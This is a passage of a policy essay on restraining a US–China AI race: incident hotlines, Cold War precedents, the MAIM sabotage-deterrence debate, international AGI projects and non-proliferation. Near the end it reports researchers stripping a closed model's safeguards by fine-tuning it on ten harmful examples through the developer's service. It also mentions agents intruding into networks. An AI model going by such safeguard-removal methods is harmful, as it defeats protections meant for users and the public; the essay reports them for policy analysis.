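Still, the dialogue might affect the race a little, since the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggested that evidence of a rival's caution could be calming. Exchanging methods for testing models would provide some such evidence and reveal less about capabilities than giving advance notice of large training runs would. Incident reports are more ambiguous, because reporting that an agent has broken into a well-defended network means admitting poor control but also reveals to the rival how capable the agent is.

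### Two Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the AI channel to this "red telephone", though the original was a pair of teleprinter terminals. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistakes in interpreting speech.

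The hotline prevented a possible misunderstanding on 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it through a region where Soviet warships were operating. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate. The message was short and arrived quickly, and the Soviet fleet could check it against what the aircraft did.

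The same link could not settle a real conflict of interest. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its operations. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter did not believe. Each leader understood the other's position well enough, so better communication would have helped little.

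The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, sometimes colliding, and crews practised attacks on each other's ships. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

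The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea after the Americans had sailed through waters that the Soviet Union considered closed to them. The collisions arose from a legal dispute that the agreement had not resolved.

The US–China channel currently looks more like the hotline than the naval agreement, because it provides a way to talk but no rules of conduct. An AI counterpart to the 1972 agreement might bar each side's agents from the other's hospitals and power grids, prescribe the contents of an incident report, and bring technical staff together every year to review incidents. Such an agreement would be harder to apply than the naval one, because private companies run most frontier AI systems and investigators may need weeks to trace an intrusion, whereas naval commanders controlled the ships involved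 and could usually see a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Chinese positions on strategic stability and AI

China has officially recognised the danger that these measures address. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, its government warned of strategic miscalculation, weaker mutual trust, escalating conflicts and damage to "global strategic balance and stability". Lonergan writes that Beijing also views AI as a matter of regime and party security. The Chinese and American governments may therefore disagree about which incidents are serious, for example if an American model helped to spread material that the Communist Party regarded as a political threat.

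China also uses "strategic stability" more broadly than American nuclear strategists, for whom it mainly concerns the incentive to strike first. China and the United States agreed in September to build a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect covers sovereignty, territorial integrity, each country's social system and its "core interests", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing counts Taiwan among those interests. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship. If China treats AI talks as part of this wider relationship, it may suspend them over a dispute unrelated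 to AI.

China has refused military contact with the United States during earlier disputes. In August 2022, it cancelled several military talks after the speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the United States sent technical experts to AI talks under Biden to discuss the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. The Council also considers China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor. That record matters less for an incident channel that imposes no limits. The choice of delegates still matters a great deal, because diplomats without technical support could not judge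 whether an incident report was plausible.

The Chinese complaint may be sincere. Chinese companies and leaders describe chip controls as the biggest constraint on the country's AI development, and they have reason to doubt a partner who offers transparency while trying to hold them back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University accepts that any confidence-building on AI requires both countries to move beyond the security dilemma (Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). Xiao also cites the American researcher Melanie Sisson on the practical difficulty that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of AI-powered military crisis is, and so no obvious order in which to tackle them.

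### Would either side report its own failures?

For the channel to work, the two governments must agree on what to report and how quickly, and staff it with people who understand the technology and can reach their leaders. They must also keep it open when relations are bad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Regular exchanges would let each side learn what an honest report from the other looks like before it had to rely on one.

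Governments also need to hear about accidents from their own companies. Australia learned only in September 2026 of the June intrusion into its Medicare service, as *Information Age* reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). China could hardly count on faster notice than Australia, an American ally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the US government work closely with AI developers on talks with China, because developers know their products best, while allowing for the companies' own interests. Those interests include avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, so voluntary reporting would be a weak basis for an international channel.

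A government that knows about an incident may still choose not to disclose it. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Later that year states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation, which gives a government some reason to disclose a nuclear accident before they find out, but many AI failures leave no such trace abroad.

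A government would have most reason to report an accident that had already reached its rival's networks, because the rival would probably discover it and could mistake it for an attack if it went unreported. The two governments could strengthen that incentive by agreeing that a report is not an admission of legal liability and that the recipient will not publish it. Each would have much less reason to report a failure that stayed inside a laboratory, particularly a military one, even if it revealed a flaw that the rival's systems shared.

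## Deterring a dash for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Hotlines and incident reports can clear up misunderstandings, but they cannot restrain a state that intends to pull ahead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed deterring such a state with threats of sabotage. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, and that each can deter its rival by threatening to disable the rival's most advanced AI projects. The paper calls this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

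### From threat to restraint

The reasoning has five steps.

1. State A begins a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else has it.
2. State B decides that the project threatens its survival. If A controls the system, A could dominate B. If A loses control of it, the system could harm everyone.
3. B threatens to disable the project and shows that it has the means.
4. A believes B, expects to lose the project, and holds back.
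5. B's own projects are just as exposed to A, so B holds back too.

Promises from A would do little to reassure B. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

B threatens to start with covert interference with a model's training. Only if A carried on would B escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities that reach beyond AI.

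The paper forecasts that threats of sabotage will slow AI development whether or not anyone plans it. It also recommends that governments make the standoff as stable as they can, on the grounds that it is the safest path available. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that some responses have confused the forecast with the recommendation.

To make MAIM stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that rivals agree on escalation steps in advance, so that no state launches missiles without warning, and keep discussing which AI projects each finds intolerable. States would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also open their projects to some inspection and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival could take as preparation for a dash. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while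 more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

The people who proposed MAIM have not always presented it as even-handed. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their article in TIME, describes the plan as designed partly "to maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese official who read that might well doubt that the United States would accept the same restraint, and would then have less reason to hold back.

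### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAIM and MAD both depend on mutual vulnerability. Under MAIM, states are meant to leave their AI projects open to sabotage by rivals, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

Under MAD, a state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but under MAIM it strikes first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, because of what it thinks the project will become. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American think tank RAND argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his account, peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the first strike part of the system.

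Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they drew the parallel with MAD for teaching purposes and that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that a state threatening pre-emption does not need a retaliatory force that can survive an attack. Nor does it need to be identifiable as the saboteur, since a rival may hold back simply because somebody is likely to wreck its project. They see a closer parallel in American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM only has to last some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

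This answers the complaint about retaliation but gives up a valuable feature of the nuclear balance, which is that a state with submarines at sea can wait when it receives an ambiguous warning. A state that relies on pre-emption may lose its chance if it waits. The Iranian parallel is not very encouraging either. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe the American effort as ongoing, which suggests that it has gained time without settling the matter.

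### Can a rival see the project?

A state cannot threaten a project it does not know about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are an unreliable guide to progress because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

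Arnold adds that development is spread across many laboratories and that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent monitoring a laboratory's progress from inside could also steal its methods. A government that fears sabotage also has a motive to spread false information about its progress.

These difficulties could lead the United States to see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a dash, or to miss a real dash. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones if dashes are rare. For example, analysts might review a rival's programme 1,000 times, with a real dash under way in 50 of those cases. If they recognise 90% of the real dashes and wrongly raise the alarm in 10% of the other cases, they will sound 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked at every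 alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the race to superintelligence creates this problem with or without MAIM. They argue that their transparency measures would help, and that data centres are currently too large, and give off too much heat, to hide easily underground. The earlier estimate of Huawei's computing power in Inner Mongolia, based partly on satellite images, supports their argument about large sites.

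Even so, bad intelligence undermines deterrence more than it undermines other policies. A will hold back only if it expects restraint to prevent an attack. If B may attack by mistake anyway, A gains less from restraint and has more reason to hide or fortify its work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, finds this circular. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, but can obtain them only by making a threat that depends on knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and grow into international verification. That would work if espionage is good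 enough at the start, and it may be, since they describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax.

But as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, security would have to be weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects, yet strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing advanced AI. They leave open whether any project would settle at that level.

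### Where would the red line be?

A *red line* is a limit that, once crossed, brings the threatened response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

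Abecassis considers this about as late as anyone could draw the line. The AI that writes ordinary software one month might do AI research the next, and a rival would have to notice the change and act on it very quickly. The line is also blurred, because each new model speeds up human researchers a little more. A state could therefore approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A laboratory could also automate research without aiming to, because a model that programs better is likely to do AI research better too. Developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do, and can improve it considerably after its main training ends.

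Hendrycks and Khoja answer the concern about speed by arguing that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, but no one has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Talks could make the line clearer over time, and if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would signal that a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

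The power-grid example is only partly convincing. The threshold is vague, but a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, including the state that caused it. A recursion might at first be visible only to the people in the laboratory, who could honestly disagree about whether it had begun. Ambiguity is therefore more likely to make a state cautious about large, conspicuous steps than about small ones.

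Abecassis would move the red line back to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Other states could detect both more easily and block them more reliably. But such a line would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, even for harmless uses, which most governments would probably mind more than MIRI does. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if recursion proves too fast, provided states have the transparency to enforce them.

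### How much delay could sabotage cause?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a rival down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Compute is spread over many sites with different equipment and owners. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

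Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller go further, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable than that, because the most advanced projects depend on a few very expensive data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and a rival would need a lot of time and money to protect them.

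The RAND paper also questions whether the prospect of losing a project would deter anyone. If A obeys the threat, it gives up the same project it would lose if it defied the threat and B attacked, so it might as well go ahead.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose state A values being the only state with superintelligence at 100, and a standoff in which nobody has it at 50. A will race unless sabotage is likely enough to succeed, and how likely it must be depends on how well off A would be if its attempt were sabotaged.

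| What A loses if sabotage succeeds | Value A is left with | Chance of success needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|
| Only the project it would otherwise have given up | 50 | 100% |
| The project and some ground to its rival | 40 | 83% |
| Much of its economy or armed forces | 0 | 50% |

In the first case, the RAND paper is right that A would be deterred only if sabotage were certain. Harsher penalties reduce the certainty required, but they turn a threat against a data centre into a threat of war. Abecassis describes this as a shift from *deterrence by denial*, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, to *deterrence by punishment*, which persuades it that even success would not be worth the retaliation. He considers punishment much more likely to escalate. The table assumes that A simply weighs the odds. A lower chance of sabotage might deter cautious leaders, while leaders who expected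 B to cheat would value the standoff at less than 50 and be harder to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if a rival pressed on. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods, such as recursion, would push the rival towards safer ones. Defending against sabotage would use up money that could have gone into research. A state that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue at all costs against such a response.

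Sabotage can usefully slow a dangerous project without deterring it. Two states that keep sabotaging each other while both continue to build AI are in a low-level conflict, which either could escalate. Barnett and Scher also ask whether a state could go on sabotaging its rival for years. The victim learns about its weaknesses from each attack, so the attacker might run out of methods.

### Would leaders give the order?

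The historical precedents are mostly attacks on weaker states or enemies in wartime. Barnett and Scher list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these targets could have retaliated on the scale that the United States or China could today. Barnett and Scher add that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from the two countries' current relations.

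Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and they need little excuse to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the RAND authors' description of threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rival is acting in self-defence.

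Cyberattacks are plausible given how intelligence agencies usually behave, but that behaviour is little evidence of whether a president would order an air strike. Delaney similarly writes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules.

Leaders would also need to believe that they faced a threat to their survival. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. More recently, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, as Gunitsky (2026) reported in September in *We're all going to die?*. That is a serious warning, though damage to infrastructure is a lesser fear than permanent subjugation.

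Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain, taking China as the state that threatens and the United States as the one that races. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Although each step is more likely than not, the chance that all three happen is only about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Estimates of 80% at every step would give 51%.

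Even a believable threat may be dangerous, because it could push a state to strike early, before its rival reaches superintelligence and can perhaps block the attack. The RAND analysis warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia. Arnold describes how the pressure could build as each state considers attacking because it expects the other to do so.

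### Fast progress and dispersed projects

The pace of AI development affects both the need for sabotage and the time available for it. If superintelligence emerged within days, as Arnold fears it might, a rival could not respond. If it took many years, the rival might keep up without sabotage. MAIM is best suited to a pace between these extremes, and Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

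Critics disagree about which case is likely. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, given that they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that an intelligence explosion could make a small lead overwhelming, a point Aschenbrenner also makes. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing, and new products would still need factories. If he is right, sabotage would have no obvious trigger, and states would have less reason to consider it.

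Dispersal is a more direct problem, because some strategists now recommend it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient while preparing to counter AI-enabled military capabilities as they develop. They aim to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever builds it first, and without restricting the pace of AI. Under Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also hide, disperse and defend parts of its own programme so that no single attack could disable it.

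These plans would deliberately weaken MAIM. RAND's researchers regard dispersal and hardening as stabilising, but Hendrycks and Khoja would take them as a warning of a bid for dominance. Resilience makes an attack on AI less tempting, but it also makes a dash for superintelligence harder to stop. If only one state adopted these plans, the other would remain exposed and might feel less secure than before.

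Projects may become harder to target even if no government sets out to make them so. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study of keeping dangerous AI from untrustworthy actors, explains that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy after a leading laboratory has demonstrated it, because chips and algorithms get better and other developers learn how to do the same. More actors then find it worth acquiring. Better hardware and algorithms would also help anyone trying to avoid sabotage. A threat against a handful of giant data centres might work for some years, but it would become less effective if smaller sites could eventually do the same work. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects AI-assisted verification to help in that situation, but only in the far future. Arnold objects that the tools may not exist until it is too late.

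### What the standoff would need

Barnett and Scher call the general form of this standoff a "threat of sabotage" regime. They rate the risk of war under it as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They think its stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how effectively they can sabotage them, and how long a secret advance would take. A state must be able to find and disable a dangerous project before its rival finishes it.

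Deterrence by sabotage requires red lines that each side can recognise in the other's behaviour, and sabotage that sets a project back by more time than its owners need to recover. Leaders must be willing to order sabotage, but not on the basis of a rumour. They would need a way to step back after a first attack, such as the emergency communication channels that Barnett and Scher mention. Each side must also believe that restraint will keep it safe. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own. He thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China accepted limits too.

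Even a stable standoff would leave some dangers in place. Barnett and Scher warn that two states might credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other but still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, without knowing how to control it.

Most of these conditions require monitoring. To avoid attacking a consumer chatbot service by mistake, a state needs to know roughly what its rival's large data centres are doing, and satellites alone cannot show this. It also needs some assurance that the rival has no hidden data centres. Barnett and Scher suggest arrangements like the Treaty on Open Skies, which let states fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, and perhaps a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. Inspecting how chips are used, which is itself a technical problem, could provide some of the information these measures miss.

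States could also make a secret advance take longer by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap warships. States might even have to delete models that can automate AI research, because such models could make rapid progress with little compute. It would be difficult to confirm that a state had kept no copy. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that, with such measures in place, the standoff would look much like the monitored international restrictions they prefer.

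A state that has already begun a secret project has a strong reason to refuse inspectors, so Barnett and Scher want early agreements against secrecy. They argue that if the major powers began tracking all AI chips now, a hidden data centre would become much less likely, and a later threat of sabotage would be based on better information.

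## Joint control and non-proliferation

A threat of sabotage leaves each state with its own AI programme and a reason to fear its rival's. Two older ideas would instead change who holds the technology. Under joint control, rivals develop advanced AI together or guarantee each other a share of its benefits, so being first matters less. Under non-proliferation, the leading powers keep the technology, deny it to everyone else and agree among themselves how to use it.

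A guaranteed share works by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner of a race gains 100 and the loser nothing. If both sides promise beforehand that the winner will hand over 30, the gap falls from 100 to 40. But a state that sees only a 50% chance of its rival keeping the promise expects 15 from losing, so its gap is 55. If it also plans to break its own promise, its gap is 85 and the agreement has achieved little. Designers of a joint project therefore have to make the promise hard to break.

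### The atomic plans of 1946

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The board rejected the idea of letting each country run its own nuclear plants if it promised not to build bombs and admitted inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the board concluded unanimously that a system relying on inspection held "no prospect of security", and blamed national rivalry as much as technical difficulty.

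The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, own and run every plant capable of making bomb material, and license harmless work, such as medical research, to national bodies. The authority's own staff would carry out inspections, which would be fairly simple because any such plant run by someone else would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert the others without gaining much of a head start.

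The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the proposed international authority but added swift penalties for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls were working.

To the Soviet Union, Baruch's plan meant opening its territory and halting its own bomb project while America was still armed. It also expected the United States and its friends to dominate the authority. On 19 June its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months, and negotiate controls separately. The Americans would not disarm on a promise they could not check. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission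 voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's stand on the veto made agreement harder, but the plan would probably have failed anyway. The original report had also let the United States keep its bombs during the transition, and Stalin had turned the Soviet project into a crash programme in August 1945. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The Americans also felt little urgency. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer had argued cogently that they soon would.

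### An international monopoly over AI

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version for AI, advanced chips would take the place of uranium. An international body would control the chip supply chain, or another essential input, and would be the only one to build the most powerful systems. States and companies could still write code and analyse data, as long as none could create such a system without the body.

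They expect a monopoly to need lighter monitoring because it simplifies inspection, as the 1946 board sought to do with its mines. No state should have a very large data centre of its own, so inspectors mainly need to know where the chips have gone.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also count on the project's lead to discourage rivals, and suggest that even other great powers might be unable to catch up if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources. This argument is weaker if the aim is to calm a race, because a Western project that China could never match would look to Beijing much like American hegemony and give China a reason to hurry before the gap became permanent.

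The lighter monitoring might not suffice for long, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halves every six months. At that rate, a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in three years. The joint project could stay ahead by using more and more chips, but a hidden site with too few chips to matter now might eventually have enough to build something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that some form of global verification would be necessary if even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

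States would also want protection from the body itself. One suggestion is to put its data centres where any major power could destroy them in an attack. Another is to require digital keys from several governments before a large training run can start. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own.

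### A company or a treaty organisation

Two recent proposals go into much more detail about who would own and run a shared project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping development in one or more companies and opening them to investors everywhere, including rival governments. He describes this as close to the status quo, and wrote in a preface that he was offering it for comparison rather than out of great conviction. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply.

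| | Open Global Investment | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country | 52% for the United States, 15% for the other founders, 10% for all countries in good standing, 23% for sale |
| Votes | By class of share, for example 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each | In proportion to equity, but none for companies |
| Benefits | Dividends and a rising share price | Profits and access to advanced chips for members; some profits and access to AI models for outsiders who comply |
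| Rival projects | Still possible unless governments agree otherwise | Members need approval for very large training runs, and outsiders lose their benefits if they train without it |
| Exit | Sell the shares | No withdrawal clause; new terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner |

A shareholder's voting power need not match how much of the company they own. Under Bostrom's illustrative share classes, someone with 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares would outvote the holders of the other 99%, in one-vote shares, by about ten to one. He wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, but would allow the shares with the most votes to go to the company's founders or to countries that accept rules for responsible AI.

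Under Forethought's plan, the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies cannot vote, and outsiders would buy their equity in stages. If only the founders' shares carried votes at first, the United States would hold 78% of the votes (52 out of 67), enough to reach two-thirds alone. The founders' agreement would then be the only check on the United States, but Forethought's draft treaty leaves out that requirement.

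Forethought and Bostrom both worry that the United States might seize the project once it had succeeded. Forethought would put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country a switch to shut the centres down. It would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founding countries. Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them a signed message. He also counts on wealthy and powerful Americans to defend a company they have invested in. These safeguards go well beyond promises, but a switch cannot recover a copy of the model that somebody has already taken, and a government might be able to disable switches on its own soil.

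The exit terms need more work in both designs. A government that sells its shares gives up its influence but is still affected by whatever the company builds. A state that left Forethought's organisation would keep everything it had learned and perhaps a large data centre, and the other members might not know whether it was only leaving or also starting its own dash. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at least requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and state its reasons.

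### Would the leader share?

Intelsat offers some encouragement for joint control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. It chose to share one with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries' consent to ground stations on their territory. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for the most important decisions. To get a quick deal on good terms, it promised to renegotiate later, and from 1973 the new agreements capped its votes at 40%. Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years of its founding.

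The United States gave up less in that case than it would with AI, because armed forces set up their own satellite systems. Intelsat was also a project among friendly countries, and the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The precedent therefore shows that a leader may share with allies whose help it needs. America's allies have similar leverage in AI, since they could withhold chipmaking equipment or discourage their citizens from working on American projects. China would be asking for much more than these allies while having much less to offer.

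Forethought hopes that China will join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But it does not propose China as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse. To join, China would have to put its frontier programme under the control of an organisation in which its main rival held a majority. Bostrom asks less of China. He accepts that shares in an American company would not persuade rivals to abandon their own projects today, but thinks they might make those projects a little less urgent. A rival might also fear that the United States would keep the best systems for itself, and dividends would do little to make up for that.

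In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller is slightly more hopeful. He suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing if allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. He adds that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, and that a state's actions matter more than its words. Recent American actions would not help. The United States moved to tighten chip controls three days before the November summit, so it is unlikely to offer China an equal share soon.

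### Why non-proliferation has the stronger precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that, of the multilateral options for powerful military technologies, only non-proliferation with norms of use has a strong historical precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and now has about 190 parties. Informal clubs such as the Wassenaar Arrangement serve a similar purpose. Its 42 member states exchange information and police the transfer of weapons and related technology to outsiders.

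Great powers keep what they already have under such arrangements. They also risk less if someone cheats, because the tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons alters the balance of power far less than the first. Inspectors can concentrate on goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than examining what happens inside a rival's laboratories. A club can also act without everyone's consent, as the American restrictions on chip exports show. Members would still need norms for their own conduct, but they might have to disclose only their military doctrines. The understanding reached at Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions could be an early norm of this kind.

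Such clubs need constant maintenance because their members want to sell to outsiders and are tempted to overlook violations by friends. When the Cold War ended, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western export-control committee. Nuclear non-proliferation lasted because the superpowers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. Even so, South Africa built nuclear weapons undetected. A similar regime for AI would need comparable effort from the United States and China, which would have to cooperate on it while competing over almost everything else.

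### Copying, theft and open weights

AI would be harder to contain than enriched uranium. A state that obtains some uranium has only that amount, whereas anyone who steals a model can make unlimited copies and avoid the cost of training it.

Many developers give away open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, and no government can recall the downloaded copies. One such model, DeepSeek's R1, competed with leading American systems despite export controls on chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run compressed versions on ordinary computers.

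Outsiders can also defeat the restrictions that remain. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Keeping the model's weights secret did not prevent this, because the researchers retrained it through the developer's own paid service. Smugglers also evade restrictions on hardware. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

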